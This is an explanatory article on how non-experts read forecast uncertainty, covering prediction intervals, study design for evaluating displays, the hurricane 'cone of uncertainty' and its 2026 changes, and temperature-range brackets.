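# How non-experts read predictive uncertainty: intervals, density plots, colour codes and written caveats

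## What an uncertainty display shows and how understanding of it is tested

Forecasts of tomorrow's temperature, a hurricane's path or next week's hospital admissions are rarely certain. The model behind a forecast usually assigns probabilities to many outcomes, and someone then decides how much of that spread to publish. This spread, called predictive uncertainty, describes how far the outcome may differ from the single best forecast. An uncertainty display is any graphic, number or wording that shows it. Many of the people who act on these displays are non-experts, meaning readers without training in statistics. Some are professionals, such as an experienced emergency manager who has never computed an interval. For several decades, psychologists, cartographers and visualization researchers have studied how non-experts interpret these displays and whether a caption, colour or caveat changes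 their interpretation. The findings are hard to compare without knowing what each display represented and what participants were asked.

### One forecast in several formats

Suppose a weather model gives tomorrow afternoon's temperature a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 4 degrees. The mean is the point forecast, the single best estimate. It looks the same on its own whether the standard deviation is 1 degree or 8. In the textbook section *Prediction intervals*, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos argue that this can make a point forecast almost worthless.

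A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future individual outcome with a stated probability. For a normal distribution, the 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the mean, and the 95% interval extends 1.96. The 80% interval here runs from about 14.9 to 25.1 °C and the 95% interval from about 12.2 to 27.8 °C. Both come from the same forecast, so a reader who sees a wide range without its percentage cannot tell whether it reflects a high stated probability or an uncertain forecast. The same forecast gives about an 11% chance that the temperature exceeds 25 °C.

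A confidence interval, by contrast, estimates an unknown fixed quantity, such as a true average. The method used to calculate it captures that quantity in a stated share of repeated samples. If a climatologist has 100 independent years of records for the same date, again with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is about 19.2 to 20.8 °C. More than four in five individual days would fall outside it, so anyone who mistakes it for a prediction interval will badly underestimate how much one day can vary. Technical papers do not always distinguish the two. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2021), a review of uncertainty in machine learning, uses "confidence interval" for the range around a predicted number of crimes, which is a prediction interval in the sense defined above.

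The endpoints of an interval don't show how probability is distributed between them. In the temperature forecast, the two degrees around 20 have about 20% of the probability, and the two degrees just inside the upper end have about 12%. A reader who assumes the probability is spread evenly would give each band 16%. Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, describe one experiment in which most participants inferred a roughly bell-shaped distribution, while those with weaker number skills inferred a flatter one. Other experiments in their review found that people tend to assume an even spread.

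A density plot adds the missing shape. It uses the height of a curve or the darkness of a shaded band to show how probability is spread over possible values. The reader can easily see the single peak and the thinning tails, but not the 11% chance of exceeding 25 °C, because that probability is an area under the curve. The curve is still at almost half its peak height at 25 °C, so a reader who mistakes height for probability will think a hot afternoon much more likely than it is. A quantile dotplot draws the distribution as a small number of equally likely dots, so the reader can count dots instead of judging an area. With twenty dots, about two lie above 25 °C.

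Coloured categories simplify further. Suppose a map paints amber every place with a 10% to 30% chance of exceeding 25 °C. The town with the forecast above, at 11%, is amber, and so is a town with a mean of 22.8 °C and the same standard deviation, where the chance is about 29%. Readers can see the band at a glance, but not the nearly threefold difference within it. Sometimes less detail is appropriate. Bhatt and colleagues describe a diagnostic system that passes doubtful patients to a doctor. At that point, the amount of uncertainty may be all that matters, and the full distribution would be a distraction.

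All of this assumes that the stated probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the events occur. Over many days, 80% intervals should contain the temperature on about 80% of them, which can't be checked from a single day. Chatfield (1998), in an earlier paper also called *Prediction Intervals*, warned that computed intervals tend to be too narrow, because forecasts of new data usually miss by more than the model's fit to old data suggests. One cause, according to *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016), on the statistics site freerangestats.info, is that standard methods for time series typically account for random individual errors but ignore uncertainty about the model's estimated parameters. Outside the laboratory, a reader who mentally widens a published interval may therefore come closer to the truth than one who reads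 it exactly.

Calibration does not make a forecast useful either. A forecaster who published the whole year's distribution of temperatures as each day's forecast would be perfectly calibrated, but would not help anyone decide what to wear that day.

### Comprehension, decisions and acceptance

Researchers who ask whether a display "works" may be measuring comprehension, decision quality or acceptance. Comprehension is whether people extract the right information, such as the most likely temperature or the chance of passing 25 °C. Decision quality is whether they then choose well, given known payoffs. Acceptance is how far they adopt the forecast, judged by what they do with it. Trust, as reported on a questionnaire, is related to acceptance and often measured in its place.

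Reading a probability correctly and making a good decision with it do not always go together. For example, a school might be able to hire fans for an exam hall for €100, and stand to lose €1,000 if the hall passes 25 °C without them. If the chance of that is about 11%, doing nothing carries an expected loss of about €106, so hiring is slightly better. If overheating would lose the school only €800, the expected loss falls to about €85, and the school should not hire the fans. With €1,000 at stake, the head teacher might read the 11% correctly and still decide against the fans, perhaps because 11% seems too low to act on. A colleague who cannot state the probability might make the better choice by ordering the fans out of habit.

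*In Pursuit of Error* (Hullman, Qiao and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 86 publications from 1987 to 2018 that evaluated uncertainty graphics, and sorted their contents into 372 chains of question, measure and analysis. Accuracy was the criterion in 36% of the chains and decision quality in about 4%. The most common kind of measure, at 43%, was self-report of satisfaction, perceived effort or confidence. An experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc was one of the few to measure decision quality. Participants received a budget and decided after each forecast whether to pay to salt a road. They also lost money if it snowed on an unsalted road. The money left at the end measured the quality of their decisions.

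Acceptance is harder to measure. *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026) notes that earlier map studies inferred trust from proxies. One study asked participants whether they would use the same type of forecast again, and another recorded which houses they chose on a hazard map. Neither proxy is an attitude scale, and only the second involves a choice made while the display was available. A finding that a display "maintained trust" can therefore mean quite different things, depending on the proxy.

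Preference is the easiest thing to ask about and the least informative. Joslyn and Savelli report a comparison of climate graphics in which participants said which figure they found easiest to understand and then answered factual questions, such as how many models projected a decrease in summer temperature. Perceived ease was largely uncorrelated with performance on the questions but closely related to preference, which suggests that perceived ease and preference both reflected something other than understanding. That was probably familiarity, since people tend to like what they have seen before. They may therefore prefer a familiar format to a new one that they would favour after a month's use.

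*UncertaintyVis* (Zhang, Aurelia and Tang, 2026) presents a system that turns hedged phrases such as "nearly 70,000 square meters" into charts with visibly imprecise edges. Three quarters of the 12 participants preferred the charts to plain text. Matching tests showed that the bar and pie charts worked but the line charts needed a fundamental redesign, a problem that the overall preference for charts could not reveal.

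Confidence has similar weaknesses. People tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. Only two of the 86 publications in the survey by Hullman, Qiao and colleagues distinguished confidence in right answers from confidence in wrong ones. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), stated confidence also did not reliably indicate decision quality.

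### Two controls

Nearly half of the chains in that survey (170 of 372) aimed only to compare uncertainty graphics with one another. Such a comparison can identify the best display in a set even if all of them do harm or all of them have no effect. Joslyn and Savelli call for two more groups of participants.

To measure what an uncertainty display adds, a study needs a group that sees only the point forecast, because people already have intuitions about uncertainty. In earlier work, participants given a single predicted temperature expected the real one to differ, and correctly expected the difference to grow for days further ahead. Sometimes a display adds a good deal to these intuitions. In one experiment, people had to combine conflicting readings of the same quantity from several sensors. Those who saw only point estimates tended to take a plain average, while those who saw each sensor's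 uncertainty gave more weight to the reliable ones. About a quarter of the chains in the survey (98) included a baseline of this kind.

The other group receives the same information in numbers alone. Readers bring habits from other pictures to a new one, which can mislead them, so the comparison tests whether the picture helps enough to justify using it. In a study of shipping decisions, participants saw the uncertainty in sea-ice thickness as a box plot, a fan of shaded bands, a set of possible lines or a sentence of the form "30% chance of ice >1 m thick". Their decisions did not differ consistently between formats, although the set of lines made the uncertainty seem greater than the other formats did, even though all four conveyed the same amount. In a wildfire study, people made similar evacuation decisions from coloured maps and from text when they had time to think, but made better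 decisions from the maps under time pressure. Without a text group, the first study might have been taken as evidence that graphics help, and the second as evidence that they help whether or not people are short of time.

Even with both controls, the way a study asks its questions can hide a misreading. Participants who are asked "How uncertain is this forecast?" learn from the question that the graphic shows uncertainty. A reader at home may miss this and take the graphic for a picture of some definite quantity, which is called the deterministic construal error. Joslyn and Savelli recommend first asking an open question about what the graphic means. They also recommend a separate group for each format, because one well-designed display can teach participants how to read the next.

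### When no answer can count as wrong

In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue that researchers who measure decisions should call one bad only if participants had enough information to work out the good one. Their test is whether an ideal participant, who perceives the display perfectly and reasons without error, could identify the best response. If not, nobody else's response can count as a mistake.

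The formal version has four ingredients: an uncertain state θ (delay or no delay), a signal v (the display), an action a, and a scoring rule S(a, θ) that attaches a payoff to each combination of action and state. The ideal participant first converts the signal into probabilities,

q(θ) = π(v, θ) / Σ π(v, θ′),

where π is the joint probability of signal and state and the sum runs over all possible states θ′. The best action is then the one with the highest expected score, Σ q(θ) S(a, θ). A study therefore has to supply the scoring rule and either q itself or the means to derive it. It also has to judge people by the expected score and not by luck. Someone who carries an umbrella on a 70% chance of rain has not erred because the afternoon stayed dry.

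Their running example is a choice whether to book a flight that may be late. One scoring rule awards 0.5 for booking a punctual flight, deducts 1 for booking a delayed one, deducts 0.5 for passing up a punctual one and awards 0.8 for avoiding a delayed one. Under this rule, booking is right only if the chance of delay is below about 36%. If both kinds of mistake are penalised equally, the threshold is 50%. At a 40% chance of delay, booking is therefore wrong under the first rule and right under the second, and a participant who has been told neither rule can only guess what the researchers value.

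In a longer version of the example, participants know the payoffs and know that an AI model's predictions are 80% accurate, but they are not told how common delays are. The description of the model's confidence score also doesn't make clear what the score is conditional on. If a model is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones, its predictions of delay are correct 80% of the time when half of all flights run late, but only about 31% of the time when one in ten does. In the second case, a traveller who faces equal penalties for either mistake should book even if the model predicts a delay. Researchers who see participants follow wrong advice in such a study and conclude that they rely on it too much are judging them using information the participants were not given.

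An earlier version of the paper, Hullman, Kale and Hartline's *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024), adds a hypothetical experiment closer to everyday graphics. Participants see election forecasts in one of three formats and say whether they would vote. They earn a bonus if their candidate wins a simulated election, but voting costs nothing and their vote doesn't affect the result. The imagined researchers praise the format in which participants' willingness to vote depends most on how close the race is. But participants earn the same whether or not they vote, so no format can have produced better decisions.

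A complete decision problem also lets researchers identify where a participant went wrong. The participant may start from the wrong background odds, misread the display, combine the two badly, or hold sound beliefs and still choose a poor action. In the exam hall example, a head teacher who thinks 25.1 °C is the highest possible temperature has misread the display, and a better graphic might help. Another head teacher may understand the 11% probability but, with €1,000 at stake, refuse to spend €100 because the event probably will not happen. That error is in the choice of action, so redrawing the interval will not correct it.

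Hullman, Kale and Hartline checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Their criteria applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Ten of the 39 (26%) gave participants enough information to justify such conclusions, seven in every condition and three in some. The share may differ for studies of weather graphics, but participants need enough information in any study that scores their choices.

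Although life rarely gives anyone a scoring rule, the paper argues that leaving one out does not make an experiment more realistic, because people outside the laboratory have goals, even if unspoken, that they don't bring to a paid task about imaginary flights. The paper acknowledges that a randomized experiment without payoffs can still show that a display changed what people did, though not that they did badly. The critique mostly doesn't apply to questions of plain comprehension, such as what the most likely temperature is, because the display determines the answer whatever the participant's goals. It does apply when a researcher shows only the ends of an interval and asks for the chance of exceeding 22 °C, because the answer depends on the shape of the distribution, which the participant never saw.

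### How often published charts show uncertainty

Most readers get little practice with any of these formats. Of 612 graphics that publishers such as The Economist, FiveThirtyEight and the OECD put online in February 2019, 449 presented data intended for inference, and 14 of those (about 3%) showed uncertainty visually. *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (Garro, Wisbar and colleagues, 2026) reports 75 graphics showing uncertainty in about 900 articles from 17 German- and English-language outlets between January 2024 and April 2025. These counts do not reveal a trend, because the first is out of a number of graphics and the second is out of a number of articles.

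To find out why, the same researchers spent a day in May 2025 with 11 data journalists from seven newsrooms, six in Germany and one in Switzerland. Some reasons were practical. Many datasets come without any measure of uncertainty, computing and explaining one takes more time than daily news allows, and the bands around several parties' poll lines soon overlap and become hard to read. Other reasons were editorial. One team chose not to stress in a poll graphic's legend that two parties' ranges overlapped, because it wanted readers to see that one party was ahead, although the overlap puts that lead in some doubt. The journalists also feared that readers would misread the graphic, leave the page or take an admission of uncertainty as a sign of unreliability. All of them came from German-speaking newsrooms, and the organizers had sought out people with experience of showing uncertainty, so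 journalists elsewhere may have other reasons or be less conscientious about showing it.

The fear that showing uncertainty will reduce trust has less support than the fear that readers will misread it. Joslyn and Savelli report that people in their experiments trusted forecasts with numerical uncertainty more than single-value forecasts, and that this was also true of people with no more than a high school education. Garro and colleagues cite evidence that numerical ranges do not reduce trust, while verbal hedges slightly lower perceived reliability. The journalists had little evidence beyond click rates, completion rates and reader comments, and they asked researchers for studies that compare the same graphic with and without its uncertainty.

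## The hurricane forecast cone

When a tropical storm threatens the United States, many people follow it on a map with a white cone ahead of the storm. The National Hurricane Center, the federal office in Miami that issues the forecasts, introduced this graphic in 2002. Henson (2026) reports in *Check out the brand-new hurricane 'cone of uncertainty' graphics arriving this season* that the cone map drew more than 70% of page views on the Center's website in the five days when Hurricane Irma was approaching Miami in 2017. The cone marks the probable path of the storm's centre. It does not show the storm's size or where damage will occur, though many readers think it does.

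### How the Center builds the cone

The National Hurricane Center forecasts the position of a storm's centre 12, 24, 36, 48, 60, 72, 96 and 120 hours ahead. It places an imaginary circle around each position, and the cone encloses the area that these circles sweep out along the track. The Center sets the radius for each number of hours ahead so that two thirds of its forecasts over the previous five years missed by less than that distance. For the Atlantic, the Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* (2026) gives radii of 39 nautical miles (72 km) at 24 hours, 95 (176 km) at 72 hours and 200 (370 km) at 120 hours.

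Every storm in a season gets the same set of circle sizes, regardless of how large the storm is or how hard it is to forecast. Scientific American's *How to Decode a Hurricane Forecast* explains that cones differ mainly because storms move at different speeds. The faster the storm, the farther apart the circles and the longer the cone.

The rule has changed once. The first cones used the average error over ten years, and the two-thirds rule replaced this in 2007 (National Hurricane Center, 2026).

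### Two thirds of what?

James Franklin, a former head of the Center's hurricane specialists, told Scientific American that the cone is "designed to fail one third of the time". The figure is about right for both a single hour and the whole track, but for different reasons.

Each circle is sized to contain the storm's centre about two thirds of the time. The 72-hour circle has a radius of 95 nautical miles. A storm that follows the expected path but runs half a day late may be outside its 72-hour circle and still inside the cone. The chance that the centre is inside the cone at any single hour is therefore higher than two thirds.

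A whole track has more chances to leave the cone than a single position does. If the errors at the eight forecast hours were independent, the chance of staying inside all eight circles would be (2/3)⁸, or about 4%. In practice the errors are closely related, since a storm that is left of its predicted track at 48 hours is usually still left of it at 72. Most timing errors also don't take the storm out of the cone. From its past forecasts, the National Hurricane Center (2024) estimated that the entire five-day track stays inside roughly 60–70% of the time. Whole tracks therefore also leave the cone about one time in three, but this figure comes from past forecasts and doesn't follow from how the Center draws the circles.

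Neither figure is the chance that the storm will hit a particular town in the cone. Two towns on opposite sides of the 120-hour circle are 400 nautical miles apart. The storm's centre cannot be over both at that hour, so they cannot both have a two-thirds chance. *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017), a paper by specialists, makes this mistake when it states that locations inside the cone have a 66% likelihood of being struck by the storm's centre.

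### What Florida residents believed

*An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the "Cone of Uncertainty" Graphic*, by Evans, Broad and colleagues, reports a 2019 online survey of 2,847 Florida residents. Respondents saw a standard cone graphic, without the storm's name or date, and answered true-or-false questions about it. The table lists the most common mistakes.

| False statement | Share who thought it true |
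|---|---|
| The graphic gives the size of the storm | 44% |
| The graphic shows areas where damage will occur | 40% |
| The cone shows all possible paths of the storm's centre | 48% |
| The cone shows that areas outside it are not predicted to be damaged | 48% |
| The dotted part of the cone shows the storm at its largest | 58% |
| The dotted part shows where heavy rain will fall | 46% |

The dotted part actually marked days four and five of the forecast. Only 18% of respondents answered all five questions about the overall graphic correctly, and 18% answered all four about the cone correctly. Answering by coin flip would have produced about 3% and 6%, respectively.

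An error rate of 48% on a true-or-false question is close to chance, so many of these respondents may have had no firm belief. On the damage question, someone who agreed that areas outside the cone "are not predicted to be damaged" may have meant only that the graphic contains no damage prediction for them, which is true. Inattention probably also inflated the errors. More people said they would be most worried by the letter D, for a tropical depression, than by M, for a major hurricane (29% against 26%). Some may have read the ranking scale backwards, or hurried through a 55-question survey that paid $1.05.

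More educated respondents got fewer answers right on the questions about the full graphic and the dotted area. Older and richer respondents did better, which makes the education result odder, because education and income usually rise together. Evans and colleagues call the result surprising and don't explain it. They report its direction and statistical significance but not its size. About 2,500 people gave their background, so even a correlation as weak as 0.04 would be significant. The survey gives no support to the assumption that education makes people better at reading the cone, though it would be rash to conclude that it makes them worse.

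The sample also differed from Florida's population. The researchers recruited respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Most respondents (60%) were under 35. More than half (54%) had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 30% of Floridians. Hispanic residents made up 16% of the sample and 26% of the state. Because older people did better and more educated people did worse, a representative sample might have scored higher. But the sample was also richer than the state's population, which might have raised its scores.

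Earlier evidence from real storms suggests that careless survey answers do not explain all the misreadings. Eastern Research Group's review of 56 studies and government reports, *Support for the Cone of Uncertainty Social and Behavioral Science Research Project* (2020), describes an official assessment of Hurricane Charley in 2004. The assessment found that many people had watched the forecast line, which led to a landfall near Tampa, and ignored the possible landfalls on either side. The Center removed the line from its default map in 2009, but visitors can still switch it on. Even so, an assessment published after Hurricane Matthew found that people were still fixated on the "skinny black line".

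The line may also help by prompting people to prepare. In one experiment from the same review, people searched simulated broadcasts, newspapers and websites as a hurricane approached. Those who saw maps with the line prepared more than those who saw only the cone, even when they lived far from the predicted path.

### Drawing many possible tracks

Surveys can show that people misread the cone, but not which part of the drawing misleads them. Ruginski and colleagues (2016) compared five drawings of the same forecasts: a cone with a centre line, a cone without one, a cone whose colour faded as probability fell, a single track, and an ensemble display of many possible tracks. According to seminar slides from King's College London, participants rated the damage to an offshore platform from 1 (none) to 7 (severe).

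According to Padilla and colleagues' summary of the results, people using any of the three cones expected more damage at a point on the centre line late in the forecast than at an early one, whereas with the ensemble they expected less. The ensemble gave them the better answer, because the storm's centre is less likely to pass over any particular point later in the forecast. People who saw a cone were also more likely to report that the display showed the hurricane growing, which is another example of the deterministic construal error.

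In their own first experiment, Padilla and colleagues tried to isolate this mistake. They told students to assume that the hurricane would hit an oil rig marked on the map, and asked some of them to choose its diameter on arrival from nine circles. Assuming a hit made uncertainty about the path irrelevant, and neither the cone nor the ensemble shows the storm's later size. The researchers concluded that people could still read the cone's widening outline as information about size.

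Ensembles can lead readers to overestimate the risk at places that a drawn track happens to cross. *Dynamic Ensemble Visualizations to Support Understanding for Uncertain Trajectories* (Witt and Clegg, 2021) reports a second experiment in which participants chose which of two rigs the storm was more likely to damage. The right answer was always the rig closer to the middle of the forecast. Participants always chose that rig when a track ran through it, but when a track ran through the farther rig and missed the closer one, they chose the farther rig 40% of the time. The tracks are only a sample of what might happen, and another sample from the same forecast would run through different places. A homeowner between two lines therefore has no reason to feel safer than a neighbour directly under one. Drawing more tracks would narrow the gaps, but at some point the tracks merge and readers can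 no longer tell them apart.

Ensembles can still show what a cone hides. As Irma approached Florida, many of the predicted tracks ran up either the east or the west coast, and a single cone covered both without showing that these routes were more likely. In 2004, forecasters correctly predicted that Hurricane Jeanne would loop, but the cone for that forecast became a circle, which did not show readers where the storm would go next.

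Witt and Clegg tried replacing the lines with movement. In their display, 18 small squares move from the storm to the coast in about a seventh of a second, each along a possible path. Twelve stay within the area a cone would cover. In the first experiment, students marked the stretch of coast they would evacuate. The 15 students included in the results marked a stretch nearly 27 miles wider with the squares than with a cone. In the second, eight students decided whether to evacuate individual towns. They evacuated about 95% of the towns well inside the cone's area with either display. They evacuated 39% of the towns beyond its edge with the squares and 8% with the cone.

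Movement may add little, because still lines led to similar evacuation rates in a third experiment. The advantage of showing many paths is also less certain than it appears, because the cone covered only two thirds of the possible paths, while the squares included six that ran outside it. The squares therefore showed more of the forecast as well as using a different format. A cone that covered more of the possible paths might also have made participants more cautious.

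### The edge of the cone and the effect of written explanations

The containment effect is the tendency to treat the edge of a drawn range as the limit of what can happen. It makes a town just inside the cone seem much more at risk than one just outside, although the difference in probability is tiny. In *The Impact of Familiarity on Visualizations of Spatial Uncertainty*, Witt, Clegg and colleagues looked for the effect in 42 students. Twenty of them attended the University of West Florida in Pensacola and had good reason to know that a hurricane can strike outside the cone. Six months before the study, Hurricane Sally had come ashore about 30 miles from the city and closed the campus for ten days. Three days before landfall, Pensacola had been just outside the cone.

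The instructions quoted a caveat from the Center's website, "Hazardous conditions can occur outside of the cone," and explained that the cone did not show the storm's size. The Florida students still evacuated 78% of the towns inside the cone and chose not to evacuate 79% of those outside it. The Colorado students, who had much less exposure to hurricanes, were willing to evacuate towns somewhat farther out. When the display used moving dots, both groups' evacuation rates fell gradually with distance.

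An abrupt change is not a mistake in itself, and no single cut-off was correct, because the instructions did not quantify the losses from evacuating or from being hit. But the Florida students' cut-off stayed at the edge however wide the cone was, so they were apparently responding to the line rather than the risk. The widest cone spread the same probability over about three times as much coast as the narrowest, which made a town on its edge only about a third as likely to be hit.

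Everyone in that study read the caveat, so it can't show whether the caveat helped. Boone, Gunalp and Hegarty (2018) tested the effect of explaining the cone's graphical conventions in two experiments, comparing instructions that included the explanation with instructions that did not. They measured whether participants agreed with common misconceptions and how much damage participants predicted at different places and times. The explanation reduced agreement with the misconceptions, but it lowered damage predictions in only one experiment.

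People can evidently learn that the cone doesn't show the storm's size and still not apply this to a particular forecast. Even the one change in damage predictions, an overall fall, is hard to interpret. Someone who has understood the cone should predict less damage at distant points on the centre line, but perhaps more just outside the edge. An overall fall might mean only that the explanation made the storm seem less alarming.

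Boone, Gunalp and Hegarty also found qualitative differences, hidden by the averages, in how individuals' damage predictions varied over space and time. If, for example, half of a group expects damage to rise along the track because the storm seems to grow, and the other half expects it to fall because a hit becomes less likely, the average may be flat and match neither half's predictions. An explanation that changed the minds of only the first half would look like a weak effect on everyone. The researchers suggest tailoring explanations to what a person already knows and believes.

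### Redesigns that changed little

If the hard edge causes the containment effect, an obvious remedy is to remove it. Millet, Majumdar and colleagues tested two redesigns on 43 university students in *Exploring the Impact of Visualization Design on Non-Expert Interpretation of Hurricane Forecast Path*. One had a blurred outline, new warning colours and a "How to Read the Cone" text above the map. The other used three shades of grey to show the areas expected to contain the storm's centre 33%, 50% and 67% of the time, with a longer text and a separate map for the warnings.

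Each student saw nine past storms in all three designs and distributed numbered chips among eight compass directions to show where the storm's centre might go. The researchers compared the students' answers with those of three experienced meteorologists. Neither redesign brought the two groups' answers closer together or changed where the students looked. But the task concerned the path of the centre, so the scores might not have shown whether students learned from the blurred edge that places outside the cone are also at risk. Each redesign also changed several things at once, and one change may have cancelled the benefit of another.

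Adding numbers didn't help much at first either. Eicher, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Developing Experimental Probabilistic Intensity Forecast Products for Landfalling Tropical Cyclones*, tested the Center's four prototypes for showing how strong a storm might be at landfall. Each added a table to the cone map, giving the chance of landfall in each region and the "strongest reasonable" intensity, which the storm has a 10% chance of exceeding. Two of the four also gave the probability of each hurricane category.

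In a survey of 1,058 Floridians, the prototypes differed little from the ordinary cone on most measures, but respondents rated their own understanding of the ordinary cone higher, at 3.98 out of 5 compared with 3.60 to 3.81 for the prototypes. Familiarity may explain some of that gap. The researchers revised the prototypes after reading respondents' comments and holding focus groups with the Center's partners, and in a second study the new versions improved understanding of some parts of the intensity forecast. Nearly 90% of respondents wanted at least some percentages in their forecasts, although the first prototypes had included percentages without much benefit.

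### The cone in 2026

The Center made three changes to its standard graphic on or about May 15, 2026, according to the official notice, *Operational Implementation of the National Hurricane Center Tropical Cyclone Track and Error Cone Graphic* (Rhome, 2026). The map now shows hurricane and tropical storm warnings and watches inland as well as on the coast. Pink and blue hatching marks places under both a hurricane watch and a tropical storm warning. The whole five-day cone is now solid white, without the dotted area for days four and five.

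The last change removes the feature that 58% of respondents in the Florida survey mistook for the storm at its largest. They may make the same mistake about the wide end of the white cone, since it still looks like something that grows. The map also no longer distinguishes the first three days from the less certain last two.

The inland warnings add information about danger outside the cone that the cone itself cannot show, but a Florida State University study suggests that their effect is modest. Researchers showed people in Florida and Georgia either the older graphic or the then-experimental version with inland warnings. According to the university's *FSU study finds new hurricane graphic helps people identify watch areas*, the new version helped people identify places under a watch but not places under a warning, which is the more urgent alert. It also did not change how much risk they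 perceived or whether they intended to protect themselves.

The Center also published an experimental cone alongside the standard one during the 2026 season and invited comments until November 30. The experimental cone separates two kinds of error. Along-track error is how far the storm's centre is ahead of or behind its predicted position. Cross-track error is how far it is to the left or right of the predicted track. The standard circle combines both into a single distance, as if the forecast were equally likely to be wrong in every direction. The experimental cone uses ellipses, and the National Hurricane Center (2026) expects the storm's centre to be inside each one 90% of the time.

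Robbie Berg, a meteorologist at the Center, told Henson that going from 67% to 90% mostly makes the cone longer rather than wider, because timing accounts for most of the error by day four or five. As a simplified example, suppose that errors across and along the track are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 50 and 100 nautical miles. A circle that holds 67% of positions then has a radius of about 113 nautical miles. An ellipse that holds 90% extends about 215 along the track but only 107 to either side. The ellipse is slightly narrower than the circle despite its higher percentage, because it can extend further along the track without also getting wider. The real experimental cone, however, is a little wider than the standard one.

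The ellipses may hold fewer than 90% of storm positions. The Center bases the axes of each ellipse on the 90th percentile of each kind of error. If the axes equal those percentiles, the ellipse in the same example would extend about 164 nautical miles along the track and 82 to either side. With normally distributed errors, it would hold only about 74% of positions, because a storm can stay within the 90% limit for one kind of error and exceed it for the other. The axes would have to be about 30% longer to hold 90%. The Center's description does not mention such an adjustment, and real errors are not exactly normal, so only a count of past storms could show what share the ellipses hold.

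A 90% chance for each ellipse also does not mean a 90% chance for the whole track. The Miami Herald's *Hurricane cone of uncertainty will look a little different in 2026 storm season* (2026) nevertheless captioned the experimental cone as having a 90% chance of containing the storm's path. The Center's count of past tracks happens to support a similar caption for the standard cone, but the Center gives no such count in its description of the experimental cone.

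### Which misreadings a larger cone can cure

Readers who believe the cone contains every possible path would be less wrong if it were a 90% cone. If the ellipses perform as intended, the storm's centre will be outside the ellipse for a given hour about one time in ten instead of one in three. Readers would have fewer unpleasant surprises without having to learn anything new. But they might also trust the edge more and be less prepared for storms that cross it.

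The cone describes only the storm's centre, so no percentage can correct the belief that places outside the cone are safe. In 2022, Hurricane Ian veered towards the right-hand edge of its cone and came ashore near Fort Myers, less than 36 hours after the forecast line had pointed to the Tampa Bay area. Henson recounts that the storm surge caused major flooding as far south as Naples, well outside the cone. A larger cone might have included Naples, but only by accident, because the calculation does not include a storm's size. The experimental cone also widens with time, so people would probably still wrongly believe that it shows the storm growing.

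The containment effect could make a larger cone more influential than its designers intend. If people respond to the edge wherever the Center draws it, as the Florida students did, moving it outwards will lead more of them to consider themselves at risk. Some of them should, but others would be inside a cone year after year with no serious consequences and might learn to ignore it. Lengthening the cone limits this problem. On a fairly straight track, stretching the middle ellipses adds almost no area, because neighbouring ellipses already cover that ground. Most of the added area is beyond the predicted five-day position, where people have the most time to wait for a better forecast.

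## Temperature ranges drawn as brackets

The hurricane cone combines an outline, a centre line and warning colours, and any of them might mislead a reader. A temperature forecast can give just a best estimate and the two ends of a range. Savelli and Joslyn (2013), in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users*, tested such forecasts in three experiments. The range helped people, but many of those who saw it as a graphic did not realize that it showed uncertainty. The two psychologists first noticed this mistake, the deterministic construal error, in this work. People also make it when they take the width of the hurricane cone for the size of the storm.

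### How the interval helped

Participants estimated temperatures and decided whether to take precautions, such as issuing a freeze warning. A control group saw only the point forecast for the day's high or the night's low. The others also saw an 80% prediction interval, either as a bracket or in words. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, a later review by the same researchers, shows an example in which the best forecast for the day's high, 41 °F (5 °C), is in the middle of a bracket from 38 to 44 °F, and a key explains each number. The text version gives an "80% chance that the daytime high will be between 38F and 44F".

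The researchers asked participants for the highest and lowest temperatures that would not surprise them. Participants who had the interval gave a narrower range than those who had only the point forecast. The narrower range isn't necessarily more realistic, though. Temperatures should fall outside an 80% interval on one day in five, so anyone who gave its ends as their answer would be surprised that often.

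The interval also made participants more decisive and better at recognizing unreliable forecasts. Suppose the best forecast for the low is 34 °F, two degrees above freezing, on each of two nights. The control group had no way to tell these nights apart. If the 80% interval is 33 to 35 °F on the first night, the chance of freezing is below 1%, assuming a normal distribution. If it is 28 to 40 °F on the second, the chance is about one in three.

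Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka (2017), in *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts*, found that the benefit extended from college undergraduates to a wide group of users and did not depend on education. In another experiment, reported in *Communication of uncertainty in temperature forecasts*, undergraduates on average identified the most probable of several temperature outcomes more often when they had a table or bar graph of the uncertainty, but in some cases the extra information did harm.

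### The day's high at the top of the bracket

The researchers found the error when they asked participants for the most likely temperature, which was at the middle of the bracket. 36% of participants instead read the top of the bracket as the day's high and the bottom as the night's low. In the example, such a reader would expect a high of 44 °F, although the forecast gives only about a 10% chance of a high above that.

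Every version of the forecast had a prominent key, so the experiments show that a key is not enough to prevent the error. They do not show how many people would have made the error without one.

At first, the researchers thought their drawing was causing the error. They replaced the solid lines with broken ones, and then the bracket with a bar whose ends were blurred and transparent, as visualization experts recommend for uncertainty. They also turned the bracket around so that people would read the best forecast first, and put the key inside the forecast, where it seemed impossible to ignore. The error rate stayed about the same. Next they drew a line between the day's high and the night's low to show the real daily change, but participants still made the error. Some even made it when the forecast was a single temperature with a plus-or-minus figure, such as 41 ± 3 °F, which requires readers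 to calculate the ends of the range themselves.

Only the text version worked. With it, 94% of participants correctly identified the day's high and the night's low.

Joslyn and Savelli conclude that the errors were at least partly due to using a graphic. The plus-or-minus result complicates this, since that format was hardly a graphic. The version with the key inside the bracket also used nearly the same words as the text version, but referred to "these two values" instead of naming them. The text version put both temperatures in a sentence that also said what they were. Perhaps including that sentence helps people more than removing the graphic does.

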